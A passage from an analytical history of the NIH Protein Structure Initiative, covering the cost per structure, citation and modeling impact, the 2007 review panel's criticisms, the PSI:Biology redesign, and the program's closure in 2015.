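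The second reading has more support. The total looked level partly because Pfam's curators had fallen behind on new sequences, so many novel proteins did not yet belong to any listed family. When Chandonia and Brenner compared sequences directly, they found that the number of novel structures kept rising. Nearly all of the rise came from structural genomics, while the number from ordinary laboratories stayed about the same. In 2007, according to *Science*, Levitt similarly found that PSI centers had reversed a steady decline in the number of novel structures reaching the PDB. But Mistry, Kloppmann and colleagues (2013), in *An estimated 5% of new protein structures solved today*, found that the PDB as a whole was still becoming more redundant. The 5% is the share of new structures that represented a new Pfam family. By then the PSI had moved away from family coverage.

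### What a structure cost

In 2008, supporters of the program said its production lines had cut the cost of a structure from about $250,000 in 2000 to about $66,000. Other figures for the program are two to four times higher. Most of them are accurate for the costs they include, as the pilot phase shows.

| Money counted | Structures | Cost of each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Midwest center's award, February 2004 to January 2005 (about $7.6 million) | about 113 | $67,000 |
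| Awards to all nine centers in the same 12 months ($68 million) | about 490 | $138,000 |
| Awards to all nine centers from September 2000 to January 2005 ($217.3 million) | 1,029 | $211,000 |
| Program director's total for the pilot phase ($270 million) | 1,200 | $225,000 |
| The 2007 panel's total, including beamlines and other related spending ($340.6 million) | 1,249 | $273,000 |

The first three rows use data from Chandonia and Brenner, who split each year's budget evenly among the centers. The figure for the Midwest Center for Structural Genomics, the most productive of the nine, is therefore approximate. The fourth row uses Norvell's 2005 totals. The cost rises to $284,000 if one uses the panel's total and excludes the 50 structures that the groups had solved before the awards began.

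The low figures are useful to a manager who already has a working center and wants to know what another hundred structures would cost. The last row is better for judging whether the program was worth its money, because taxpayers also paid for the slow early years and the beamlines. The 2008 figure of $66,000 has the same limits as the low figures. NIGMS expected to spend about $80 million on the whole program that year, and the centers were adding about 665 structures a year, so each structure cost about $120,000. Even $66,000 was more than the $50,000 that NIGMS had called essential in 2004, and more than three times what Sali had hoped for in 1998.

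Nobody knew exactly what a structure cost in an ordinary laboratory. In 2003 the NIGMS advisory council heard an estimate of $250,000 to $300,000 for work under a standard NIH research grant, but nobody published the method behind it. It was also unclear whether "a structure" meant every PDB entry or only a protein unlike those already solved. Chandonia and Brenner therefore gave an upper estimate of $300,000 for every entry and a lower estimate of $250,000 for every entry less than 95% identical to an earlier structure, with no cost assigned to the other entries.

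| What one counts | PSI, whole pilot | PSI, last 12 months | Other laboratories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any structure | $211,000 | $138,000 | $83,000 to $300,000 |
| Structure less than 95% identical to an earlier one | $229,000 | $147,000 | $250,000 to $902,000 |
| Novel structure (30% test) | $364,000 | $249,000 | $532,000 to $1.9 million |
| First structure in a Pfam family | $1.0 million | $829,000 | $1.5 to $5.5 million |
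| New fold or superfamily | $2.2 million | $1.8 million | $2.0 to $7.3 million |

Chandonia and Brenner suspected that the lower estimate was more accurate, since the upper one implies that the world was spending about $1 billion a year on ordinary structural biology. By the lower estimate, the PSI spent clearly less than ordinary laboratories on each first structure from a protein family and about the same on each new fold. But if repeats are counted, ordinary laboratories spent $83,000 per structure, well below the PSI's average. Those repeats include structures of proteins bound to other molecules, which biochemists often want. The study's best-known claim, that the most efficient center worked at a quarter of the usual cost, comes from comparing the Midwest center's best year with the $250,000 to $300,000 range.

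The cost comparison also depends on the size of the structures. A PSI structure almost always contained one kind of protein chain, while structures from other laboratories averaged 1.4 kinds and had slightly longer chains. Per amino acid, PSI structures cost 2% to 32% more than those from ordinary laboratories over the whole pilot, but 15% to 34% less in its last year.

Chandonia and Brenner asked readers to treat all these figures with great caution. Outside collaborators did some of the centers' work at their own expense, which made the centers look more productive. But the centers had also bought equipment that had not yet paid for itself, and they had computing and reporting duties that ordinary laboratories did not. The costs for both groups may exclude synchrotron time. Ordinary laboratories often benefited from years of earlier biochemistry on a protein, which was not counted in the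 cost of the structure.

### The Steitz laboratory

The best ordinary laboratories did better than the averages suggest. Chandonia and Brenner looked at three of them, including the Yale laboratory of Thomas Steitz, who criticized the PSI's unbound structures. His laboratory ran on about $1.5 million a year, compared with $5.7 million for the average PSI center. From January 2000 to January 2005 it contributed 46 entries, at about $166,000 each.

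These were far more difficult structures than the PSI's. One was the large subunit of the ribosome, the cell's machine for making proteins, and that structure alone included six proteins with folds nobody had seen before. The laboratory's entries contained 12.2 different chains on average, so each chain cost only $14,000. The laboratory also solved the first structure in 23 Pfam families. At $1.5 million a year, each family cost about $330,000, slightly less than at the Midwest center in its best year and well under half the PSI's recent average.

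This is not a fair test of ordinary laboratories, because Chandonia and Brenner chose the three for doing well on the study's own measures. They also warned that these measures favor people who work on large complexes, since one success can add a dozen new proteins. The PSI could not have used its budget to create fifty more laboratories like Steitz's. The comparison does show that a production line was not the only cheap way to find new families, and that a laboratory could find them while studying how a particular molecular machine works.

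### Citations

Chandonia and Brenner also counted how often other scientists had cited the papers that reported the structures. They compared all 104 structures that PSI centers deposited between September 2001 and August 2002 with 104 chosen at random from ordinary laboratories' deposits in the same months. By November 2005, the PSI structures had a mean of 11.0 citations and a median of 4. The others had a mean of 21.0 and a median of 11.5, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.0001).

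Missing papers account for roughly 40% of this gap. The centers had not published a paper on 34 of their 104 structures, while only 6 of the others lacked one. Among published structures alone, the mean is about 16 citations for the PSI and 22 for the others. The published PSI structures also attracted less interest than their mean suggests. The two most cited papers, with 107 and 61 citations, described the overall work of a center, and each counted for two structures. Without those four structures, the mean for all PSI structures, including unpublished ones, drops to about 8.

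Among ordinary laboratories, novel structures got more citations than familiar ones, but this was not true of PSI structures. In a smaller sample of 20 PSI structures, the only one with a new fold had no citations. Chandonia and Brenner attributed the difference between the two groups to ordinary laboratories choosing new structures that an established group of researchers was waiting for.

The study estimated that each citation cost about $19,000 for the PSI over the whole pilot and $13,000 at its latest costs, compared with $12,000 to $14,000 for ordinary laboratories. This comparison is generous to the PSI because the ordinary sample consisted of PDB entries, which on the lower estimate cost $83,000 each, or about $4,000 per citation. However, the study could not correct for papers that describe several structures, and three years is a short time for the structure of an unstudied protein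 to attract citations.

### Proteins that became possible to model

The PSI's planners cared more about models than about papers, and the program did better on models. Nair and colleagues, most of whom worked at PSI centers, measured what they called novel leverage. They used a fixed copy of UniProt, the main public database of protein sequences, from February 2008, when it held about 5.7 million proteins. For each protein, they credited the first structure in the PDB that could serve as a template for at least 50 of its amino acids. They required a match so close that it would almost never occur by chance.

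Between July 2005 and September 2008, the PSI contributed almost 9% of the world's new structures. Those structures were the first usable templates for 135,000 proteins, or 29% of all the proteins that became possible to model in that time. Choosing large families therefore worked as intended, at least by the centers' own definition of a usable template. Nair and colleagues acknowledged that other groups might define the term quite differently.

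The returns were falling, though. Dividing their totals by the number of structures gives about 150 newly modelable proteins per structure in the pilot phase and about 70 in PSI-2. The centers had started with the largest families, so the later ones were smaller. Fewer than 30% of the families they targeted in PSI-2 had yielded a structure, and an average protein from a higher organism took five to ten times the resources of a bacterial one.

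Nair and colleagues also found that the share of UniProt that scientists could model had grown at a roughly constant rate since 1992. Extending the trend from 1994 to 2000 would have correctly predicted the 2008 level without taking the PSI into account. They argued that growth would have slowed without structural genomics because the remaining proteins were harder, and a slight slowdown before 2000 supports this. If they are right, the program spent several hundred million dollars to keep coverage growing at its old pace. That may still have been worthwhile, but the planners had wanted coverage to grow faster.

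They estimated that covering the rest of the 2008 database would take 16 years at that pace, and they called the assumption of steady growth overly optimistic. Meanwhile, the number of known sequences was growing exponentially and the mix of organisms they came from had changed profoundly, as Khafizov, Madrid-Aliste and colleagues (2014) pointed out in *Trends in structural coverage of the protein universe*. These changes were redefining what programs like the PSI could contribute.

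### Quality without a race

In *Race to the Bottom*, the economists Hill and Stein (2025) found that structural genomics groups did careful work, even though they ran like production lines. The study asked whether competition to publish first makes scientists cut corners, and used these groups as its example of researchers who were not racing. Its sample has 20,434 structures, of which 4,219 came from structural genomics groups around the world, including the PSI centers.

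They first estimated how important each protein looked before anyone solved its structure, using facts such as its organism and the number of earlier papers to predict its citations. They then scored each structure on three technical measures: how detailed the X-ray data were, how well the model fit data held back from the fitting, and what share of the amino acids were in implausible positions. Quality here means how well the researchers did the work, not how useful the structure is.

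Ordinary laboratories produced their worst structures for the proteins that looked most important. Structures of proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations scored about 0.7 standard deviations lower on quality than those at the 10th, and researchers finished them more than two months faster. Rushing would explain the lower quality, but so would difficulty, if important proteins are harder to solve. A comparison with structural genomics groups helps separate the two explanations, because difficult proteins are difficult for them too. Their quality also fell as importance rose, but only by about 0.26 standard deviations, and they spent more time on important proteins. Hill and Stein attribute the remaining difference, about 0.4 standard deviations, to competition. For proteins that looked unimportant, the two kinds of laboratory produced equally good structures.

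Structural genomics centers differed from ordinary laboratories in more than their motives. They solved smaller and simpler structures, though controlling for size hardly changed the result. Putting every protein through the same robots and checks may also give a center consistent quality, with or without competition. In a survey experiment Hill and Stein ran in several sciences, researchers who believed a project was very competitive worked faster and did fewer quality checks. Competition is therefore a likely cause of the difference in quality, but how much of the difference it explains is uncertain.

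The damage in ordinary laboratories was mostly temporary, since later teams usually solved the important proteins again and did it better. But each repeat cost about $120,000, and Hill and Stein estimate the total cost since 1971 at $2.3 to $6.6 billion. A structural genomics group that solved a structure properly the first time saved some of that money, but no cost-per-structure figure for the PSI includes the saving.

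These groups also shared their results sooner. On average they deposited a structure 0.6 years after collecting the data, compared with 1.7 years at other laboratories, largely because they seldom waited to write a paper. Only 19% of their structures were ever described in a paper, against 83% of those from elsewhere, so biologists usually had no article explaining what the protein might do.

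## Were the structures worth having?

In June 2007 NIGMS assembled nine scientists to assess the Protein Structure Initiative. The assessment was the first in a series of reviews of the institute's large programs. Janet Smith, a structural biologist at the University of Michigan, chaired the panel. NIGMS asked the members to examine the program's original goals, its technology, and the effect of its structures on biology. They could also advise on the program's future.

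The panel met for one day, on September 24, 2007. The program's leaders and advisers spoke for two hours and answered questions for half an hour. Three skeptics, Walter Chazin, Philip Cole and Stephen Harrison, then led a 90-minute discussion of their reservations. Members also had written answers from the centers and replies to a public questionnaire. The questionnaire, issued through NIGMS's *Request for Information (RFI)* (2007), was open for four weeks that summer.

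Those replies came from people who felt strongly or had been urged to write. Tom Terwilliger, who by then ran one of the specialized centers, emailed crystallographers a list of accomplishments they might want to mention. The replies therefore can't show what biologists in general thought. But a clear majority of the replies, including some from supporters, criticized the program for its lack of biological relevance, and his lobbying doesn't explain that criticism.

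The panel may have favoured small laboratories. Five of its nine members worked for the Howard Hughes Medical Institute or held its investigator posts, which support individual scientists. But the panel also included Michael Levitt, who had credited the PSI, based on his analysis, with reversing the decline in novel structures.

In the first half of its December 2007 report, the panel judged the centers against the goals NIGMS had given them and was positive. Nobody had known in 2000 whether an automated production line was feasible. The centers had built one, and its crystal structures were as good as those from individual laboratories. In the second half, the panel judged the goals themselves. It called the concepts behind the program "seriously flawed", found that the large centers were not cost-effective in terms of benefit to biomedical research, and urged the NIH to reconsider the whole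 program.

The PSI's own advisory committee reached a much milder conclusion in the same month. According to NIGMS's *Joint Meeting of the Research Center Directors and the PSI Advisory Committee*, the committee's members thought the choice of proteins was good and advised "fine tuning, not radical alterations", though one wanted more attention to biological relevance. The committee and the panel both thought the centers were productive. But the committee had helped to steer the program for years and mostly asked whether it was following its plan, while the panel also asked whether the plan made sense.

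### Could anyone finish the catalogue?

The PSI's strategy assumed a manageable number of protein families. The panel cited a recent analysis that had sorted more than 10 million sequences into about 300,000 clusters of similar proteins. By its own crude estimate, about 10,000 of these clusters included a protein with a known structure. The PSI had contributed about 15% of those in seven years, which is about 1,500 clusters, or 0.5% of the total.

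The number of known protein families was also still rising. *Science* reported that more than half of the families found in a survey of DNA from the world's oceans were new. The panel concluded that the program was open-ended and that full coverage was unattainable.

Jeremy Berg, the NIGMS director, published a reply alongside the report. He agreed that the number of families was growing about as fast as the number of sequences. But he said that most new families had only one or a few known members, and that most new sequences fell into families biologists already knew. Guy Montelione made a similar case in February 2008.

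The size of the families matters. Suppose biologists know 1,000 proteins, of which 800 belong to one family and the other 200 have no relatives, so each counts as its own family. A center that solves one structure from the big family has covered 0.5% of the 201 families and 80% of the proteins.

Real families are less lopsided but follow the same pattern. NIGMS's *Report of the Future Structural Genomics Initiatives Meeting* includes figures that John Moult presented at the October 2008 planning meeting. More than 20,000 families had a single member, but families with three or more members contained 87.7% of all sequences. The number of families with at least five members seemed to be leveling off at around 9,000. By then, Levitt had done a new analysis that was more favorable to the PSI than the panel's report had been. He found that the number of single-domain protein families was leveling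 off at about 25,000. Scientists had structures for a quarter of these families, enough to model half of all known sequences at least in part.

The panel's figure of less than 1% was therefore misleading, because it gave a family with one member the same weight as a family with ten thousand. Counting structures without asking what each is worth is the same kind of mistake.

However, Berg's reply works only for people who can use rough or partial models. Levitt found that nearly all the new variety came from known domains joined in new combinations, and Nair and colleagues estimated that over 75% of natural proteins have more than one domain. Modelers could build each domain separately, but the panel thought that fitting the domains together accurately was even harder than modeling a single domain. Schwede, Sali and colleagues noted in *Outcome of a Workshop on Applications of Protein Models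 in Biomedical Research* (2009) that about a quarter of sequences matched no known domain pattern.

At the usual 30% threshold, scientists in 2008 had a structure or could build a model for 35% of human proteins and for 28% to 51% of those in the most popular model organisms. NIGMS put the coverage at 75% to 90% if less accurate models were counted.

Progress was slow even on the large families. In October 2005 the production centers divided up 1,269 families of unknown structure. Three years later, 33% of them had at least one solved structure, and laboratories outside the PSI had solved a third of those. At that rate, covering the whole list would take nine years, or longer if the easiest families were solved first.

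### What rough models were good for

The panel said that homology models in 2007 could not reliably predict how a protein changes shape, how small molecules dock with it, or the shape of stretches missing from the template. Even the active site, the pocket where an enzyme does its chemistry, starts to differ in detail when relatives share less than about 80% of their sequence. Drug designers therefore need a structure of the target itself or of a very close relative. The PSI mostly chose proteins less than 30% identical to anything in the archive, so the panel was not surprised that the PSI's structures had done little for drug development.

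Gregory Petsko, who had warned the planners in 1999 against overselling, made the same case more fiercely in *An idea whose time has gone* (2007). He argued that models are accurate only above about 50% sequence identity, and that even a structure of the right protein can show the wrong shape. The leukemia drug Gleevec blocks an enzyme that switches between an open and a closed form. Gleevec binds to the closed form, but the only structure available while Novartis was developing the drug showed the open one.

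Moult told *Science* that the panel's complaint about accuracy was "a complete red herring". He said the PSI had promised structures that would let modelers apply existing methods to more proteins, and had never promised to make modeling more accurate. By one estimate, modelers could now build over 40,000 models that would otherwise have been impossible. Berg added that a rough model is enough for some purposes, such as seeing where in a protein a mutation falls.

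Moult's description fits what the program measured better than it fits the program's mission. The stated long-range goal was to make "the three-dimensional atomic-level structures of most proteins" easy to obtain from their DNA sequences. By Sali's 1999 figures, models built near the PSI's 30% threshold are useful but fall far short of atomic-level accuracy. To reach its goal, the program needed either far more structures per family or much better modeling methods.

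The PSI spent little on modeling methods. In 2008 NIGMS gave $1.3 million to two modeling centers and $1.9 million to a group of modeling grants, together less than 5% of the PSI's $68.1 million budget, although Sali had estimated ten years earlier that better modeling might be worth several years of experimental output. The panel suspected that the neglect of modeling had reduced the value of the structures. Spending on modeling would not have raised the structure count, which may be part of the reason there was so little of it. But the original plan also treated structures as the thing in short supply, so the small modeling budget could have come from an honest misjudgment.

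Models of protein structure did get better. In the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), a contest held every two years, modelers predict structures that nobody has published yet. Moult, who ran it, said that the share of models close enough to the real structure to add useful information rose from 60% in 2002 to 80% in 2006. The PSI supplied most of the test proteins. Moult was careful not to give the PSI sole credit for the improvement, and NIGMS staff wrote in their summary of the 2008 meeting that the program did not yet seem to have had much effect on the state of the art.

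Schwede and colleagues, several of whom worked at PSI centers, collected cases in which models were useful. They cited an estimate that 11 of the 21 antibody drugs on the market in 2007, including the cancer drugs Herceptin and Avastin, were designed using homology models. This is good evidence that modeling is useful, but it provides almost no support for the PSI because the papers they cite on these designs date from 1992 and 1997, before the program began.

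Another of their cases is closer to what the PSI's planners had in mind. Researchers used the crystal structure of one bacterial enzyme to model about 100 of its relatives, then docked possible starting materials into each model by computer. The results suggested that many of the relatives acted on different molecules from the original enzyme, and laboratory tests confirmed several of these new functions. The models were good enough to suggest what to test, but a team that cared about these enzymes still had to choose them and do the experiments.

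Catherine Peishoff of GlaxoSmithKline, a member of the panel, informally surveyed drug, biotechnology and chemical companies about homology models. Most used them, but usually built their own and saw little value in modeling without a specific application and user in mind. Their answers weaken the case for building a general stock of models before anyone needs them. Peishoff still wanted structural genomics to continue, because she thought its tools and facilities had been enormously useful.

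### Structures without a biological question

The panel's harshest criticism was that the structures had "minimal relevance for biology". Nearly all proteins work by joining other proteins, binding small molecules, changing shape or picking up chemical modifications. The initiative mostly solved single proteins on their own, so its structures showed none of this. Petsko wrote that solving structures in isolation has no more intellectual content than assembling a car.

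Berg replied that about 35% of the PSI's structures belonged to proteins with an experimentally assigned function, and that another 45% had a function assigned by computer. Only about 20% had no assigned function.

Berg's percentages show that most of the proteins were not complete mysteries, but they don't measure how often a structure taught anyone what a protein does, which was the panel's complaint. For example, a sequence search might place a new bacterial protein in a family of enzymes that use water to split other molecules. The protein then has a computed function before anyone solves its structure, and the structure may add nothing about which molecule the protein splits. Jacquelyn Fetrow told the 2008 meeting that such broad labels were not detailed enough to help experimenters.

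Solving the structures of proteins whose function was unknown could be worthwhile too. Ian Wilson said that no other group was concentrating on these proteins, and that the centers had solved 275 novel structures from families of unknown function. A structure could also help biologists find a protein's exact function when they knew only the general type. Tm0936, a protein from the bacterium *Thermotoga maritima*, belonged to an enzyme superfamily with a known class of reaction, but nobody knew which molecules it acted on. Frank Raushel, Brian Shoichet and their colleagues docked candidate molecules from a database of natural metabolites into the structure, used the results to guess what the enzyme acts on, and confirmed the guess in the laboratory.

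The panel knew of this success but thought the many uninformative structures far outweighed it. By late 2008 the Protein Data Bank held about 1,500 structures of proteins with unknown function, and each would need someone to work out what the protein did, as Raushel had. *Structural genomics and the Protein Data Bank*, a later review, also notes that many of the PSI's structures were of such proteins.

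NIGMS and its advisory council had agreed at the start that the PSI would leave the study of protein function to other scientists. In December 2007 Stephen Burley, who directed one of the production centers, was still asking whether the centers should be allowed to do functional experiments on their own structures, according to published NIGMS minutes. The panel complained that the centers had little incentive to follow up their most interesting results. The centers apparently also lacked permission to do some of that work.

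Counting structures probably did some harm to the choice of proteins. The program's target selection committee included no cell biologists or geneticists. The panel found it unsurprising that the committee did not choose proteins for their biological importance, since the program was judged by the number of novel structures. The program could have added a few biologists at little expense, but the centers would have had to give up easy structures to solve the harder proteins those biologists wanted.

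Moult said much the same in private at that December meeting, where he told the rest of the steering committee that the PSI had become "too inward-looking" because of its early focus on the technical challenge of reaching 3,000 structures. He also thought its choice of targets had become too disconnected from biologists, and he wanted outside scientists to start choosing some targets immediately. The members agreed, but several advised against large changes midway through the phase. Moult defended the program in *Science* three months later, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

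In a January 2008 editorial in the journal *Structure*, Burley, Wilson and other leaders of the production centers argued, as *Science* reported, that novel structures complemented traditional structural biology, which kept returning to the same questions. It is reasonable for someone to study what other laboratories don't, but this argument can't settle whether the structures were worth about $100,000 each, because it would justify studying any unexplored protein at any price.

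They could point to individual successes. Montelione told Service in 2005 about a bacterial enzyme that causes antibiotic resistance by modifying the cell's protein-making machinery. The enzyme's structure suggested compounds that might make existing antibiotics work again, and led to a separate research program. Wilson said in 2008 that basic research takes time to prove its relevance and that the benefits would be "very great" in two to three years. The panel could hardly have tested that claim in 2007, when half of the structures were less than three years old.

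### Getting the results to biologists

Critics and defenders agreed most about dissemination. The centers deposited their structures promptly in the public archive, but most were never described in a paper, and the panel thought that most biologists neither used the archive nor knew how to. In ordinary laboratories, structural biologists publish a paper explaining what a structure reveals about the protein's function. The PSI had sped up the production of structures but had not found a faster way to explain them.

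Scientists who wanted something from the program had to search each center's website separately. The Joint Center for Structural Genomics had helped create a wiki called TOPSAN, where anyone could add notes on a structure, but fewer than a quarter of the center's own structures had notes. NIGMS did not set up a repository for the centers' cloned genes until September 2006, six years into the program. A year later, only three institutions had finished the legal agreements needed to share their materials.

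Berg answered that the centers had always been required to make their information and materials available, and that a central website, the PSI Structural Genomics Knowledgebase, was now running along with the repository. The website opened in February 2008. Under the old arrangement, requests went to the individual centers, and the panel found that only two groups from the pilot phase had received many requests for plasmids, the small rings of DNA that carry a cloned gene. NIGMS had funded neither group in PSI-2.

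The repository's first results were also poor. By October 2008 it had filled 21 orders for 31 PSI plasmids. The Harvard collection that housed it held about 97,000 plasmids and had sent out about 13,000 in the previous nine months. At the same rate, scientists would have ordered more than 1,000 of the nearly 10,000 PSI plasmids the repository had processed by then. The comparison is unfair because many of the PSI plasmids had arrived late and few people knew about them, but late arrival seems unlikely to explain all of a roughly fortyfold gap.

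David Eisenberg, who chaired the 2008 meeting, called outreach a major failing of the program. It is less clear how much more useful the structures would have been with better outreach. Smith pointed out that scientists eagerly used the human genome data as soon as it appeared, and nobody had to ask whether the project was worthwhile. The comparison is a little harsh, because biologists need much less training to use a gene's sequence than to use a protein structure.

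Drug companies are a better test of whether the structures were worth having, because they employed structural biologists who knew how to use the archive, which made poor outreach a much smaller obstacle. Yet Peishoff reported no immediate or obvious benefit to the industry from the PSI's structures. Better outreach would have helped some biologists, but expert users still would not have needed most of these structures.

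The PSI's methods were used more widely than its structures, though uptake was uneven. At Stanford's synchrotron, automation that the PSI had accelerated let about 75% of users collect data from their own laboratories by 2007. The centers had also published around 500 papers on methods, which averaged 14.9 citations each. Their techniques for cloning and purifying proteins had spread less widely, and some scientists told the panel they were disappointed that the program had found no general solution for difficult soluble proteins, including many from higher organisms.

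Petsko said that none of it had helped his own work, because the slow steps in a good project are usually biochemical and solving the structure is rarely one of them. Banci, Baumeister, Heinemann and colleagues, a group of European structural biologists, found this hard to believe. They replied in *An idea whose time has come* (2007) that anyone who regularly visited a synchrotron could see the progress, including the use of crystals that would have been too small a few years earlier. Petsko answered that these advances mainly helped people who solved structures in bulk. The numbers from Stanford suggest he was wrong about that, but the panel agreed with him that making the protein was still the main bottleneck.

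### What else the money could have bought

Petsko calculated that the PSI's $60 million a year would pay for 100 to 200 grants to individual scientists. The average NIGMS research grant was $343,000 in 2004, so $60 million would cover about 175, which is within his range. He thought such grants produced better science because they started with a hypothesis.

Berg told *Science* that if the program closed, its money would return to the general NIGMS budget, and structural biologists would have to compete for it with everyone else. Individual grants in structural biology would rise from about 6.3% of the institute's budget to perhaps 6.7%, or by roughly $8 million a year. Scientists who had worked for the PSI would be applying for the same grants, so the field could easily end up worse off.

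Terwilliger had done a similar calculation in his email to crystallographers. The PSI took about 3.5% of the NIGMS budget. If the institute spread that money evenly, the $130 million a year for general structural biology would grow by about $4.5 million, enough for around 10 new grants. About 120 investigators whom the PSI had supported would then compete for them.

These calculations were a good reason for a structural biologist to support the program, but not for NIGMS to continue it, because the rest of the money would still have paid for research in other fields. If a cell biology grant did more good than the same amount spent on PSI structures, it was a better use of the money, even if no structural biologist received it.

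The panel also estimated the PSI's share of the field. It put other major American funders' spending on structural biology at $370 million a year, then subtracted a third to a half for training and for research on function, which the PSI did not support. On that basis, the PSI's centers accounted for a fifth to a quarter of all spending on solving structures. Berg objected that the panel had used $85 million a year for the PSI, when its 14 centers actually cost about $65 million. But the panel's shares based on $85 million were higher, at 26% and 31%. The range of a fifth to a quarter implies a budget of just under $60 million for the centers, which is less than Berg's figure. Counting only the four production centers, at $40 million, lowers the share to between 14% and 18%.

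None of these shares measures what the structures were worth. Cole, one of the three skeptics, said the issue was how to get "the most bang for your buck", but neither side had an estimate of the benefit per dollar for the PSI or the grants that might replace it. The panel relied on its members' judgment that structures were most useful when they came with biochemistry, genetics and experiments in living cells. Citation counts from the pilot phase supported that judgment, but they were early and incomplete.

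If the structures were so useful for finding drugs, Petsko also asked, why weren't drug companies paying for them? In fact, three companies were already helping to fund a similar effort, the Structural Genomics Consortium, along with the Canadian and Swedish governments and several foundations. The consortium's budget was $21.8 million in 2007–2008, about a third of the PSI's. Its funders nominated about 3,000 proteins as targets, mainly from humans and human parasites. Companies would evidently support structural genomics when they had a say in the targets.

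Banci and colleagues wanted the PSI to move in this direction. They planned to judge their own new European project by its biological impact instead of its number of structures, and they urged American policymakers to adapt the PSI's goals to other biologists' needs. They also conceded that structural genomics had not yet led to a drug in clinical use. Petsko took the proposal as proof that the program's supporters still didn't know its purpose after all that time and money. He wanted NIGMS to phase it out as painlessly as possible. The consortium's example suggests that he gave up on the production line too easily, since much the same methods could serve people who already had a use for the protein.

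## Why did the NIH end the program?

In September 2013 NIGMS announced that it would end the Protein Structure Initiative, as Petsko had wanted, when the current phase finished in 2015. The dates don't fit well with the obvious explanation that the NIH closed the program because a panel found most of the structures to be of little use. The announcement came six years after the panel met, and in between NIGMS had redesigned the program to answer the panel's main complaint and committed itself to five more years.

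### The redesign

In October 2008, about 30 scientists and administrators met in Bethesda to discuss what structural genomics should do next. Some ran PSI centers or advised the program, and NIGMS invited others because they had no connection to it and no obvious opinion about it. Their instructions, printed in NIGMS's *Future Structural Genomics Initiatives* (2008), were not to decide whether the program should continue or dwell on how to divide money between large projects and individual scientists. The participants could suggest improvements to a third phase but could hardly reject it, so their support for more structural genomics is weak evidence that biologists wanted it.

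The participants identified problems that suited the production lines, including groups of proteins that work together, proteins from higher organisms, and membrane proteins. In his summary, David Eisenberg warned that a simple count of structures would be the wrong measure for the first two. That year, according to NIGMS, the PSI's own investigators had also accepted that better communication was not enough and that they needed to choose targets that would reveal more about function.

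In December 2007, the program's advisory committee asked only for fine tuning. Thirteen months later, in NIGMS's *Recommendations for the Future of the PSI* (2009), it called the old emphasis on annual numbers of structures and cost per structure "inappropriate" for any future round. It wanted every target to be chosen to answer a biomedical question, and peer reviewers to judge those questions. It also proposed that the production centers use their time differently.

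| Share of effort | Production centers in PSI-2 | The committee's proposal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 70% | Protein families from the shared list | Peer-reviewed problems, which any scientist could propose |
| About 15% | The center's own biomedical theme | Biological questions of the center's choice |
| About 15% | Proteins that other scientists nominated | Better technology |

The NIGMS advisory council approved a plan along these lines the same month, which became PSI:Biology. Teams of biologists could apply for up to $2.5 million a year, for two to four years, to work with the centers. The biologists chose the proteins and studied what they did, while a center tried to solve the structures. This filled a gap that NIGMS had deliberately left in the first two phases. In an early call for these partnerships, the NIH cited the 2007 assessment as part of the background, which clearly links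 the redesign to the criticism.

Some of the program's earlier priorities survived. NIH's *High-Throughput-Enabled Structural Biology Partnerships (U01)* (2011) asked applicants for proteins of unknown structure and, except in compelling cases, discouraged proteins of known structure with a mutation or a new molecule bound. Thomas Steitz had complained in 2005 that structures with bound molecules were missing. Applicants also had to consider how many other proteins their targets would help to model, although biological importance now came first.

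### What PSI:Biology produced

NIGMS expected the total to pass 4,000 structures by the end of PSI-2, and the total reached nearly 7,000 by 2015. If that forecast was right, PSI:Biology added a little under 3,000, or fewer than 600 a year. At a budget of about $70 million a year, each structure cost roughly $120,000, about the same as in 2008. That is respectable, because the centers had taken on harder proteins and some of the money now paid for experiments on function, but the advisers had said that such figures should no longer matter. A better test would be whether the partners learned what they had set out to learn, which the number of structures doesn't measure.

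The advisers had expected progress on membrane proteins to be slow. In 2008 these made up nearly 30% of all proteins but less than 1% of known structures. Experience at two specialized centers had convinced the advisers that the fast methods for soluble proteins would not work for membrane proteins. They thought researchers would have little chance of solving a membrane protein's structure without knowing its biology well. NIGMS therefore set up separate membrane protein centers, which were to spend up to 30% of their effort on proteins from partners and nominations, compared with up to 70% at the main centers.

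In February 2012 NIGMS announced that it would close the partnership call that May, more than two years early. The announcement came before the 2013 budget cuts and before the director who ended the program arrived. NIGMS may have closed the call early because a four-year project starting in 2013 would have outlasted the centers it depended on. As a result, biologists could join by this route for less than half of the phase.

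### Who decided, and on what evidence?

An advisory council to NIGMS had concluded that the PSI was successful but had run its course, according to the fullest contemporary account, a November 2013 *Nature* news story reprinted in *Scientific American* as *Two 'Big Science' NIH Programs Get the Ax*. Jon Lorsch, a biochemist from Johns Hopkins, became director of NIGMS in August, and the institute announced the closure a month later. The council had probably formed its view before he came, because a month is very little time to evaluate a program of this size.

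The public minutes of NIGMS's main council don't show how the institute decided to end the PSI. NIGMS's *Advisory Council Minutes, May 16-17, 2013* (2013) list no item on the program in the open session. NIGMS's *Advisory Council Minutes, September 19-20, 2013* (2013) don't list one either, and they mention Lorsch's remarks on the budget only in general terms. The council spent most of both meetings in closed session.

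NIGMS published the 2007 panel's report with Jeremy Berg's reply, so scientists could read the panel's reasoning and argue with it. The open minutes from 2013 don't make clear whether anyone had checked if the partnerships were producing useful biology, or whether the council just felt that thirteen years was enough. NIGMS was more forthcoming about another large program. Its *Update on the National Centers for Systems Biology Program* (2014) announced a review that would combine data on the centers' contributions with outside experts' views.

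### Money

In March 2013, automatic federal spending cuts, known as sequestration, reduced the NIH's budget by 5%. That May, Ward Smith (2013), who headed the NIGMS branch for structural genomics, emailed the PSI's leaders that the institute would cut continuing center awards by 3.5%. Lorsch told *Nature* that the budget had contributed to his decisions about what to end.

Sequestration can't be the whole explanation. In January 2014 Congress gave NIGMS $66 million more than in 2013, nearly the PSI's annual cost, but the institute still went ahead with the closure. It also cut several kinds of continuing center award by 10%, including the kind that funded the PSI's main centers (NIGMS, *Budget for Fiscal Year 2014 and Beyond*, 2014).

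The gradual tightening of grant funding mattered more. Lorsch's figures in NIGMS's *Funding Trends and Factors Affecting Success Rate* (2014) show that the institute funded 37% to 38% of applications for R01s, the standard NIH grant for a scientist's own project, from 2000 to 2003. By 2013 it funded 21%, the lowest share in two decades, partly because the number of scientists applying across the NIH had risen 50%. NIGMS had started the PSI while Congress was doubling the NIH's budget, when a new program did not obviously take money from other research. By 2013, every center award meant rejecting other applications that reviewers had liked.

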